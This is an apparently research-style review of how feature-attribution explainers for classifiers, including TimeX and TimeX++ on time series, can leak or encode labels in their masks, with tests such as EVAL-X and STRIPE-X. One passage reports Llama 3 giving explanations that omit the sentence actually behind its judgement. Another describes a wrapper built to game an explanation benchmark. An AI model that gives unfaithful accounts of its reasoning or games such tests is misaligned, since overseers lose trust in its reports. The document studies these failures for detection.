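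The filler can make a perfect explanation look right for one class and wrong for the other. In the ten-value example, f treats a zero in the fourth position as class 0, so hiding that value with a zero changes every prediction of 1 and no prediction of 0, although the value determines both. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) studies such differences between classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates them using synthetic series with informative features at known positions. It scores each explanation both by perturbation and against those positions, which helps separate faults in the explanation from faults in the test.

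Better filler removes much of the problem, at least for images. With constant filler, rankings from the unchanged classifier correlated at only 0.15 with those from retrained networks when the top pixels were removed first, and at 0.09 when the bottom pixels were removed first. With the filler of Rong and colleagues, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. Their method, ROAD, therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

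*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on random masks that do not depend on the explainer, so the classifier learns to handle missing features without learning to infer labels from an explainer's masks. EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, also uses random masks. Both score explanations with a model other than the original f, so how closely that model matches f still matters.

### Overlap with a ground-truth explanation

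When researchers know which features determine the true label, they can compare the mask with those features. Precision is the share of the shown features that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct features that the mask shows. If readings 40 to 52 determine the label and a mask shows 20 readings, including 10 of those 13, precision is 10/20, or 0.50, and recall is 10/13, or 0.77.

A selector usually outputs probabilities, so precision and recall both depend on the threshold above which a reading counts as shown. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. AUP is the area under the curve of precision against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and AUR is the same for recall. Higher is better for all three.

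AUPRC depends only on how the selector ranks the readings, while AUP and AUR also depend on the probabilities it assigns. Suppose a selector gives 0.6 to each of the 13 correct readings and 0.4 to each of the other 87. The ranking is perfect, so AUPRC is 1. Recall is 1 for thresholds below 0.6 and zero above, so AUR is 0.6. Precision is 0.13 for thresholds below 0.4 and 1 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. If precision counts as zero above 0.6, where no readings are selected, AUP is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.25.

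Encoding usually lowers these scores, because the features that carry the code need not be the correct ones. But a code can also use only correct features. A selector could show reading 41 for arrhythmia and reading 51 for normal beats, which gives perfect precision but a recall of only 1/13. In the eleven-feature example, a mask that shows features 1 to 8 but leaves out the control flow feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 8/9, so the omission barely affects the score.

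Training on Y, by contrast, can inflate all three. The ground truth lists the features that determine the true label, and a surrogate trained on Y favours those features whether or not f used them. Jang and colleagues note that even in synthetic data, the model may not rely on the features the designers planted. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which Queen co-wrote before TimeX, calls it incorrect to compare an explanation with the ground truth when the network does not rely on the ground-truth features.

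According to Chaszczewicz, Faber and colleagues identified several ways that scoring graph explanations against known motifs can mislead. Suppose class 0 graphs contain motif A and class 1 graphs contain motif B. A network can output class 0 by default and detect only B. An explainer that marks A in a class 0 graph then gets a perfect score for a motif the network does not use. A network may also recognise a house-shaped motif from its roof alone, so the correct explanation marks only the roof and has low recall. In some datasets, trivial rules such as marking the nearest nodes also score well.

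Faber and colleagues still recommended evaluating against ground truth, but with synthetic data designed to avoid these problems. They built three such datasets, and no method they tested did well on all three. Ground truth is most reliable when a model can predict correctly only by using the features marked as ground truth. In the ten-value example, a classifier that is always right must use the fourth value, because the other nine contain no information about Y. With real heartbeats, a model can predict the label in many ways, so even an accurate f may not use the segment a cardiologist would mark.

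### The two examples on each score

The table shows these scores for the ten-value code and for the hospital model that uses feature A (raised first readings) and ignores the more accurate feature B (the spike). In the test with the unchanged f, zeros replace hidden features, and f treats a hidden A as "not raised". The ground-truth explanation is the fourth value for the code and B for the hospital model.

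| Mask | Surrogate accuracy | Surrogate fidelity | Accuracy of a new model retrained on Y | Unchanged f gives its original class | Mask shows the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values, code | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 50% | at most 0.2% |
| Ten values, fourth value shown | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital, surrogate trained on Y, B shown | 90% | 74% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
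| Hospital, surrogate trained on f(X), A shown | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The ten-value code fails in 1 series in 512, and it can show the fourth value only in those series. Retraining does not expose the code, because a new model can learn it too. Testing with the unchanged f does, because f does no better than guessing. Always showing the fourth value would give every predictor enough information.

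In the hospital example, a new model trained on Y with B visible reaches 90% accuracy, the same as the surrogate. When A is hidden, f classifies every patient as normal, which matches its original output for half of them. The mask that shows A has perfect fidelity and leaves f's output unchanged, but predictors that see only A can be at most 80% accurate. This mask has zero overlap because a cardiologist would have marked the spike instead. Overlap therefore detects the ten-value code but ranks the hospital masks in the wrong order.

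ROAR also misranks the hospital masks in its original direction. Hiding B lowers the best possible accuracy from 90% to 80%, while hiding A leaves it at 90%, so B looks important even though f ignores it, and A looks worthless even though f uses it. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, with an example in which a processed map scores better after losing all its information about the model. The error comes from retraining on Y. If the new model were trained on f's predictions instead, hiding A would lower its agreement with f from 100% to 74%, hiding B would change nothing, and the ranking would be correct.

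### Human judgements of plausibility

Researchers also ask people whether an explanation looks sensible. A crude code, such as one arbitrary pixel for each digit, would fail this test. A mask that leaves out only a control flow feature would probably pass. Training on Y can raise the score further, because experts tend to expect an explanation to include the features that determine the true label, such as the spike in the hospital example.

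Chaszczewicz describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues which shows that a sensible-looking explanation can prove little. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess on new images. Many explainers still produced maps that traced the digit, much like the maps for a network trained on the correct labels. Some numerical comparisons detected a difference between the two sets of maps that people could not see.

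Asking experts to make decisions with the explanations is a stronger test, but the results can be fragile. Chaszczewicz cites two studies of credit card fraud that recruited the same group of experts. One found that explanations improved results, while the other, with a slightly different design, found no significant difference. Leakage could also affect such studies. If the researchers use the explainer to explain the true class, its choice of features can reveal that class to the experts, who would then make better decisions without learning anything about the black box.

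## How can leakage be detected, and what have the tests found?

A test for leakage needs a predictor that can handle blanked-out features but has never trained on the selector's masks. A predictor trained on those masks can learn to read the label from the pattern of blanks, and the unchanged model f may make unreliable predictions when any features are blank. Jethani and colleagues trained their evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks, which don't encode the label.

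### An evaluator trained on random masks

For each training example, a coin toss decides whether the evaluator sees each feature. Training then maximises the average of

log q(y | m(x, r))

over the data and the random masks r. Here m(x, r) is the masked input and q is the probability the evaluator gives to the right class. L2X and INVASE use the same expression, but with the selector's mask s in place of r. After training, the evaluator stays fixed and predicts the class from the selector's masks.

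Suppose a selector shows reading 1 for every arrhythmia and hides it for every normal beat. During EVAL-X's training, reading 1 was visible in about half of the arrhythmias and half of the normal beats, so its visibility did not predict the type of beat. If the voltage of reading 1 doesn't predict it either, EVAL-X is right about half the time, while the jointly trained surrogate is always right.

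Since the mask r does not depend on x or y, the objective is an average over all possible masks. For any fixed set R of visible features, the average log-probability is highest when q equals p(y | x_R), the probability of the class given the visible values alone. But joint training also rewards the surrogate for using the fact that the selector chose R. A large drop from the surrogate's score to the EVAL-X score therefore suggests encoding.

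### Results on digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, INVASE and a control method, BASE-X. BASE-X trains its selector and surrogate jointly, but uses the optimiser and penalty of REAL-X, their own explainer. They included it to check whether REAL-X's advantage could come from a better optimiser.

Models that saw the whole image were 97.8% accurate at recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 78.0% accurate at detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays.

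| Explainer | Digits, own surrogate | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own surrogate | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

L2X selected one pixel from each digit image, and its surrogate predicted the digit from that selection with 96% accuracy. EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selections was 11.4%, about what a model would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. Almost all of the surrogate's accuracy must therefore have come from the pixel's position.

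The other two methods lost about 40 points, but perhaps for different reasons. For some digits, such as 1 and 7, BASE-X showed only a few pixels or none, which looks like a code for the digit. INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. A mask that is identical for every image cannot encode the label, so either small variations in INVASE's masks encoded it or EVAL-X handled those masks badly.

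On the X-rays, none of the three methods (L2X, INVASE and BASE-X) did clearly better than guessing under EVAL-X. The classes were almost equally common, and with 300 test images the standard error is about 3 points. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from these methods and REAL-X for 50 X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The radiologists' ranking of these three reverses the EVAL-X order, but the EVAL-X differences are too small to mean much.

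### Results on control flow features

The drops were much smaller on the three synthetic datasets, in which the sign of one feature determines which rule applies. Each has only 11 features, and so 2,048 possible masks, which allowed Jethani and colleagues to train a separate model for every mask and check EVAL-X against these models. The last three columns give AUC.

| Dataset | Explainer | Control flow feature shown | Own surrogate | EVAL-X | Separate models |
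|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L2X | 24.3% | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| 1 | INVASE | 41.1% | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| 1 | BASE-X | 35.0% | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| 2 | L2X | 31.2% | 0.790 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| 2 | INVASE | 47.2% | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| 2 | BASE-X | 24.5% | 0.805 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| 3 | L2X | 61.5% | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| 3 | INVASE | 37.6% | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| 3 | BASE-X | 27.2% | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.870 |

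INVASE and BASE-X hid the control flow feature more than half the time on every dataset, yet their AUC never fell by more than 0.063, because the visible features still predict the class fairly well. EVAL-X is therefore much better at detecting a crude code, such as one pixel per digit, than at detecting an explanation that leaves out one important feature.

Some of the drop comes from EVAL-X's own errors. On dataset 1, INVASE's AUC fell by 0.063 under EVAL-X but by only 0.036 under the separate models. L2X's AUC fell slightly under EVAL-X and rose slightly under the separate models, so it shows no sign of encoding on that dataset. Jethani and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X preserves the trend among methods, which is broadly true, although L2X and INVASE swap ranks on dataset 1.

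### Sparse masks and the wrong target

With 11 features, every mask comes up often during training. The hospital's data has 100 readings, so a mask that shows or hides each reading by coin toss shows about 50 of them, and fewer than one mask in 100 trillion shows 13 or fewer. EVAL-X would have to score a 13-reading explanation without ever having trained on an input with so few readings.

The same problem affects the image results. EVAL-X's training would essentially never have included a digit with only one visible pixel. The conclusion about L2X still seems sound, because no predictor could tell ten digits apart from the value of one background pixel. The X-ray results are less certain, because L2X showed at most ten small blocks of each image, while EVAL-X had trained with about half of the blocks visible. REAL-X scored 86.7% on the digits, so EVAL-X can handle at least some selectors'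 masks.

Sparser training masks should help. The evaluator in *Don't be fooled* can be trained on any distribution of masks that gives every set of features some chance of appearing. For example, one could pick the number of visible readings at random, from 0 to 100, and then pick which ones to show. The ideal evaluator stays the same, but the actual one trains on more masks that show few readings.

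EVAL-X can also have the wrong target, because Jethani and colleagues trained it on true labels. In the hospital example, it would score the spike (B) as highly as a surrogate trained on Y does, so no drop in score would reveal the leak. It would also rank the spike above the raised first readings (A), which f uses.

To test an explanation of f, the evaluator should train on f's outputs. *Don't be fooled* trains its evaluator by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the class probabilities for the full input. With f(x) as those probabilities, the loss is the average of

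KL( f(x) ‖ q(y | m(x, s)) )

where s is again a random mask. An ideal evaluator trained this way would rank A above B.

### Encoded explanations that pass the test

An explanation can also pass EVAL-X by showing features typical of the predicted class. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. From the model, they used only its prediction, "positive" or "negative", and showed the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. They counted an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy or AUC was more than 10 points below the original.

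The original model was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X reached 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with a hundred, so explanations of ten or more words passed. A second attack involved training four copies of the evaluator and searching for words that made the copies output the predicted class. One word was enough for 84.0% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the original.

Words like "wonderful" do predict a positive review, so EVAL-X was not exactly wrong about them. But any model that made the same predictions would have received the same explanations, so a high score cannot show that the model used those words.

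### A formal definition of encoding

The film-review result raises the question of whether an encoded explanation could get the best possible score. To answer it, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, first define encoding. Suppose a selector gives each input x one mask, e(x). For any set of features v, let E_v be 1 if the selector chose v for this input and 0 if it did not. The explanation is encoding if, with some probability above zero, it shows a set v with values a such that

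y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a.

This is essentially how Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage, which occurs when knowing that the selector chose v changes the probability of the class. In a test of an explanation of a model, y should be a class drawn from the model's output instead of the true label.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two things. First, the visible values must not already determine that the selector would choose v. Second, the choice must add information about the class:

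q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0)

A mask that always shows the same features fails the first condition, because its choice of features is never uncertain. A selector that uses random noise to choose between two features can meet the first condition but fails the second. Neither is encoding, but either may still be a poor explanation, so a test can rule out encoding without showing that the visible features matter.

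The definition covers three kinds of encoding. In position-based encoding, the choice of features alone reveals the class, as when a selector shows a patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. In prediction-based encoding, the selector predicts the class from the whole input and then shows the feature that most strongly indicates that class. For "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it might show "terrible", which describes the day. In marginal encoding, the selector uses a control flow feature to select which features to show but leaves that feature out.

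### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no encoding explanation gets the best possible score. A strong detector must also rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

They illustrate the difference with three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An ideal EVAL-X gives these results:

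| Mask | Encoding? | Accuracy | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | no | 90% | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| always a | no | 70% | −0.61 |
| always c | no | 50% | −0.69 |

A non-encoding mask has the highest log-probability. Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds for an ideal EVAL-X, so EVAL-X is a weak detector. It is not a strong detector, because the encoding mask scores higher than two of the non-encoding masks. The encoding mask also scores highest among masks that select only one feature, so the guarantee fails when users insist on short explanations, which is also when encoding is most attractive. ROAR is not even a weak detector, because it gives this encoding mask its best possible score.

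The accuracy column helps explain why the film-review explanations passed. Leaving out c makes the evaluator less confident but does not change which class it predicts, so accuracy stays at 90%. The AUC does not change either. In simulations, Puli et al. also found several encoding explanations with the best possible accuracy and AUC. Tests with EVAL-X should therefore report log-probabilities. Jethani et al. and Hsia et al. relied on accuracy and AUC instead.

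### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues turn EVAL-X into a strong detector by subtracting a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α φ

Here EVAL-X is the average log-probability, and φ, which they call the ENCODE-METER, is the average mutual information between y and E_v given the visible values. The ENCODE-METER is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding. They set the weight α to 20 in all their experiments.

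In the three-feature example, suppose the encoding mask shows a = 1. Given that value, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.9 if the selector shows a, 0.5 if it does not, and 0.7 if the selector's choice is unknown. This gives φ ≈ 0.10 nats, so STRIPE-X is −0.44 − 20 × 0.10, or about −2.5. A mask that does not encode the label cannot score below the label's negative entropy, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, so a lower score indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate.

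φ is estimated by training another model to predict from the visible values whether the selector chose v, once with the label as an extra input and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice contains information about the label beyond what the visible values provide.

The proof of strong detection shows only that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some α is large enough to rank them correctly. The necessary α grows as φ shrinks, so no single α works for every explanation. With α = 20, an encoding explanation with an EVAL-X score of −0.35 and φ = 0.01 would get −0.55 and pass.

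One test of STRIPE-X used images made of four patches. Two patches had a colour, and the other two each had a photograph of a cat or dog. If the colour was blue, the label was the animal in the top photograph, and if it was red, the label was the animal in the bottom one.

| Explanation | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
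| Position-based code | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based code | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the three encoding explanations above the non-encoding one that always shows the bottom animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and both non-encoding ones above it. It also flagged REAL-X as encoding when REAL-X could show only one patch.

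The margin for the last explanation in the table is so small that a weaker code could easily have passed, and the estimated penalty of 0.46 seems far too low. A visible dog makes the label "dog" 75% likely in general, but 100% likely if the colour selected that photograph and 50% likely if it did not. With perfect estimates, φ would be about 0.22 and the penalty about 4.3.

Errors in the evaluator can also create a code. Puli and colleagues describe an example with two features that determine the label and two that are pure noise. If a badly trained evaluator assigns probability 1 to class 1 when given only the first noise feature, and to class 0 when given only the second, a selector can get a perfect EVAL-X score by choosing the noise feature that matches the label.

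### A language model's explanations

Encoding can occur even without a selector and surrogate that train together. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge the sentiment of 10,000 artificial film reviews and pick out the words behind each judgement. Each review had one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. A second sentence either left the adjectives in place or said to swap them, so it determined which one applied to the film.

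Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below −0.69. Their EVAL-X score was −0.497 and φ was 0.114. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 picked the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective described it.

This is clear evidence of marginal encoding, but the prompt may be partly responsible. It called for all the words the model had looked at, but also for as few words as possible. A person given both instructions might well have left out the second sentence too.

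### Comparing with the best honest score

If researchers know exactly how the data were generated, they can detect leakage without training an evaluator. Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten binary features in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Because there were only 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely approximate the lowest error that any selector without leakage can achieve for a given number of visible features.

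L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, all beat that limit. TabNet predicted every label perfectly from only two features. A selector that doesn't leak the label can also predict perfectly by showing one feature from each pair and adding the other only if the first is 1, but this takes 7.5 features on average.

This is stronger evidence than a drop under EVAL-X, because it involves no evaluator whose errors could explain the result. The method doesn't work for real heartbeats, because nobody knows the true probabilities and there are far too many possible recordings.

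### Simple checks that follow from the definitions

Several less demanding checks follow from the definitions of encoding and label leakage. A theorem supports the first, but the checks are otherwise unvalidated suggestions.

One test for leakage is to change the hidden values and see whether the mask changes. The theorem of Oosterhuis and colleagues implies that hidden values cannot influence the mask if there is no leakage. Suppose the selector shows readings 40 to 52 of a recording. A tester can replace the other 87 readings with those from another patient and run the selector again. If the mask changes, and the spliced recording could really occur, the selector leaks in this strict sense. One such example proves leakage, but no number of unchanged masks can prove that there is none. A positive result may be harmless, as with a selector that always shows the highest voltage.

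One test keeps the mask but replaces the visible values with readings from a random patient, then gives the result to the surrogate. If the surrogate still predicts the original class, the prediction came from the positions. This test would detect L2X's one-pixel code. It would miss the ten-value code, in which the visible value carries the signal, and the three-feature code above, in which the surrogate repeats the visible value. A positive result also does not prove that the mask is arbitrary, because a legitimate mask that traces an object can reveal the class by its shape.

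**One test measures the surrogate's fidelity only on the black box's mistakes**, because a surrogate that follows f and one that follows Y give the same answer whenever f is right. In the hospital example, the surrogate trained on Y corrects 18 of f's 20 mistakes. Its fidelity on those 20 cases is only 10%, which reveals the problem much more clearly than its overall fidelity of 74%. The test needs new recordings, because f may make almost no mistakes on its training data. It also needs a comparison with a surrogate trained only on f's outputs, since Stanton and colleagues found that such copies can correct some of the original model's errors. The test cannot detect a code for f's prediction, because the surrogate would then reproduce f's mistakes too.

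When the surrogate starts as a copy of f, one test scores the same masks with a frozen copy and with the fine-tuned surrogate. A large improvement after fine-tuning could come from a code in the masks, from the true labels Y, or from learning to handle blanked-out inputs. A third copy, fine-tuned on random masks and f's outputs, helps separate these causes. If it does as well as the fine-tuned surrogate, the improvement probably came from learning to handle blanks. If it does as badly as the frozen copy, the surrogate probably learned something from the selector's masks or from Y.

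The frozen score can be trusted only if nobody designed f to do well on it. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that recognised masked reviews and changed the classifier's confidence to improve the test score. This raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65 without changing the predictions on whole reviews.

Leakage can be detected by shuffling the diagnoses among the training patients, training a new black box on them, and running the explainer on it, while leaving the true diagnoses wherever the explainer normally reads labels. The new black box's outputs for new patients should have no consistent relationship with their true diagnoses. If the surrogate still predicts those diagnoses better than chance over several different shuffles, the true labels are reaching it. One shuffle is not enough, because a black box trained on random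 labels might respond to the spike by accident.

This check cannot detect a code for the black box's own output, because the selector can encode random predictions as easily as sensible ones. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations of a network trained on random labels can still trace the digit, so masks that still show the spike do not prove leakage.

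## Did leakage inflate TimeX's published results?

Leakage probably did not inflate TimeX's published results, although the evidence is indirect. Neither Queen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a leakage check on TimeX, so the question has to be judged from benchmark scores. Nearly all of these scores come from comparing the masks with a known signal or testing them on the black box f, and encoding the label in the masks should make TimeX look worse on such tests.

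### The benchmarks

Queen and colleagues made four synthetic datasets, each with four classes, by inserting patterns into random background series. The ground truth is where they inserted the patterns. In FreqShapes, spikes recur through a series of 50 time steps, and the class depends on whether they point up or down and whether they come every 10 or every 17 steps. In SeqComb-UV, the class depends on whether a series of 200 steps contains two rising trends, two falling trends, one of each, or no trends. SeqComb-MV spreads the same trends over four sensors. In LowVar, one of two sensors varies very little for a stretch, and the class depends on which sensor it is and whether its average over that stretch is high or low.

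The ECG dataset contains 92,511 one-second windows from heartbeat recordings of 47 people. The ground truth is the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat, because doctors rely on it to diagnose the two conduction faults in the data. Queen and colleagues score explanations only on the faulty beats, since a normal diagnosis may depend on something being absent.

Three more datasets have no ground truth: PAM (daily activities), Epilepsy (brain recordings) and Boiler (simulated boiler faults). For these, the researchers therefore hide features and measure how well f still classifies. Liu and colleagues add two datasets of sensor readings, Wafer and Freezer.

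### Scores against the known signals

AUPRC measures how well an explainer ranks the ground-truth features above the rest. When f is a transformer, the scores are:

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| ECG | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

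TimeX++ leads on all five datasets, with its largest margin on ECG. TimeX scores higher on some of the other metrics, such as AUP on SeqComb-UV (0.941 against 0.907) and AUR on LowVar (0.900 against 0.833).

TimeX and TimeX++ may not have explained the same black boxes. Both papers report the same TimeX scores and errors to four decimal places, but they report different performance for f. On FreqShapes, f has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.972 in the TimeX paper and 0.992 in the TimeX++ paper. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the older TimeX scores and compared them with scores for TimeX++ explanations of newly trained networks.

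Both papers also test two other kinds of black box, an LSTM (a network that reads a series step by step) and a CNN (a network that scans it for local patterns). The TimeX scores the two papers report for these models do not always match. The scores for integrated gradients and TimeX++ below come from Liu and colleagues.

| Black box and dataset | Integrated gradients | TimeX, from Queen and colleagues | TimeX, from Liu and colleagues | TimeX++ |
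|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, FreqShapes | 0.928 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| LSTM, SeqComb-MV | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.405 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.504 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.651 |
| CNN, FreqShapes | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
| CNN, SeqComb-MV | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| CNN, ECG | 0.495 | 0.784 | 0.640 | 0.673 |

TimeX++ beats TimeX in all six cases by the later figures, but TimeX wins three of them by the original figures. On FreqShapes with a CNN, integrated gradients beats TimeX++ and, in the original paper, narrowly beats TimeX (0.996 against 0.994). Integrated gradients trains neither a selector nor a surrogate, so label leakage between the two cannot explain its result there.

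Liu and colleagues do not explain why their TimeX score on FreqShapes with a CNN is 0.245 lower than the original score. The gap is more than fifty times the error they report for their score. TimeX may be unstable when retrained, and leakage could explain that instability. A different black box or a small change in settings could also account for the gap.

### The occlusion tests and their error bars

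The error bars used to support the charge come from a test that hides the features an explainer ranks lowest and then measures f's AUC. Queen and colleagues originally used the test to compare TimeX with Dynamask, an explainer that fits a separate mask to each series by testing f directly. TimeX matched or beat Dynamask on all three datasets, and its AUC on Boiler was 27.8% higher on average. Liu and colleagues repeated the test and found that TimeX++ did better than TimeX and had narrower error bars.

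Their other occlusion test hides the top 10% of features and replaces them with zeros or with the feature's average. A lower score for f is better here. They rank all eight combinations of method and filler on five datasets and average the ranks:

| Method | Average as filler | Zeros as filler |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Dynamask | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| TimeX | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| TimeX++ | 2.8 | 2.0 |

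TimeX++ ranks best, but its results vary more than TimeX's in eight of the ten comparisons. On Boiler with the average as filler, the reported spread is 0.123 for TimeX++ and 0.041 for TimeX. If leakage made TimeX unstable under occlusion, its results would be expected to vary more than those of TimeX++.

Neither pattern means much, because each spread comes from only five folds (different splits of the data into training and test sets). If the fold results follow a bell curve, one spread must be about three times the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table also seems to contain copying errors. TimeX has the same score and spread, 0.4646 ± 0.0574, on Wafer and Freezer with zeros, and TimeX++ has exactly the same result on Boiler as Dynamask has on Epilepsy.

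Some of the scores are hard to interpret for another reason. They appear to be AUCs, and a classifier with no information has an AUC of 0.5, but with TimeX++ f scores only 0.36 on both Boiler and Epilepsy when zeros replace the removed features. This means f usually ranks positive cases below negative ones, so the zeros mislead it as well as removing information. TimeX++ trains its selector through f, which may help it find features whose removal misleads f, whereas TimeX never runs f on a masked series during training.

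Where ground truth is available, TimeX's AUPRC seems about as variable as that of integrated gradients, which has no surrogate. On FreqShapes, the error is 0.0034 for TimeX and 0.0032 for integrated gradients. On LowVar, the errors are 0.0033 and 0.0035, respectively.

### No experiment isolates leakage

TimeX and TimeX++ differ in at least four ways that could affect these scores. TimeX fine-tunes a copy of f, while TimeX++ uses f itself. TimeX++ adds a small network that redraws each masked series to look more like real data. The two methods also use different consistency losses and some different training settings, such as the learning rate on LowVar (0.005 for TimeX++ and 0.003 for TimeX).

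Any of these could explain why TimeX++ scores higher or has narrower error bars. Liu and colleagues would have had to change only the predictor to attribute the difference to leakage, and they report no such experiment. They suggest that TimeX's masks are uncertain on FreqShapes because its retrained classifier may introduce a bias in the data distribution, which could happen without leakage.

### Which way encoding would move the scores

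The main TimeX results are scores for the masks, not the surrogate, so a code would probably have lowered them, though the drop could be small enough to miss. Suppose a series has ten ground-truth readings and the explainer ranks them above everything except one code reading, which comes first. AUPRC then falls from 1 to about 0.80, or to about 0.90 with thirty ground-truth readings. TimeX's AUPRC of 0.832 on FreqShapes shows that its masks mostly find the spikes, so the selector can't be showing a code and little else, but it could still be showing a short code alongside the spikes.

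A selector could also encode the class by leaving out part of the real signal. On SeqComb-UV, for example, it might select only one trend when both are rising, but select both when one is rising and the other falling. This would give high precision and low recall, and TimeX fits this pattern, with an AUP of 0.941 and an AUR of 0.338. But so do integrated gradients (0.816 and 0.287) and Dynamask (0.878 and 0.103), which have no jointly trained surrogate, so low recall is poor evidence that TimeX encodes the class this way.

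One minor TimeX result does depend on the surrogate's output. Queen and colleagues grouped the surrogate's vectors for ECG recordings around the landmarks (typical explanations) that TimeX learns, and compared the groups with the true classes. The normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.191 for landmarks, 0.147 for a standard clustering method and 0.109 for randomly chosen points. A code for the class could raise all three figures, since they use the same vectors, but it would not obviously favour the landmarks.

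### What TimeX's ablation can and cannot show

Queen and colleagues also trained versions of TimeX with one part removed or replaced. On ECG, the scores were:

| Version | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeX | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.446 |
| Label consistency without behaviour consistency | 0.370 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Behaviour consistency without label consistency | 0.162 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
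| Soft mask instead of a binary one | 0.401 | 0.557 | 0.156 |
| Vectors aligned directly with f's | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.478 |

Both consistency losses matter even more on synthetic data. Removing either one cut AUPRC from 0.832 to at most 0.263 on FreqShapes, and from 0.688 to at most 0.079 on SeqComb-MV.

A short code might produce failures like these. A selector that used one or two readings as a code and left the rest at a probability of 0.5 would have an AUR close to 0.5, and the single-loss versions have AURs from 0.476 to 0.589 across the three datasets. TimeX also had an AUR of 0.475 on SeqComb-MV with an LSTM, where both papers report that its training did not converge. However, a selector that learned nothing and left every reading at 0.5 would also have an AUR close to 0.5.

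The surrogate's fidelity could help tell these cases apart, but high fidelity alone would not prove that the masks encode the class, because the surrogate receives about half of each series and may be able to predict the class from that. Telling them apart would require comparing its fidelity on the selector's masks with its fidelity on random masks of the same size. Queen and colleagues don't report either figure.

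The last row of the table addresses a different concern, that TimeX gives the surrogate too much freedom by matching only the distances between f's vectors. If that freedom led to encoding, tying the surrogate's vectors directly to f's should improve the masks. Doing so barely changed AUPRC on ECG, and lowered it from 0.832 to 0.701 on FreqShapes and from 0.688 to 0.665 on SeqComb-MV. This is weak evidence against the concern, since the direct loss may be harder to train.

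### Could TimeX have found the task's signal instead of f's?

Unlike encoding, leakage of the true label could inflate these scores by steering TimeX's masks towards the ground truth even when f used something else. The published losses don't include the true label, so it could enter training only through an extra term in the code or through f's outputs on data it had memorised.

Leakage could have inflated TimeX's results on the synthetic data only slightly. The background series carry no information about the class, so the black box f can predict well only by using the inserted patterns. The black boxes that Queen and colleagues explained had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.98 on these datasets, so they must have used at least part of those patterns.

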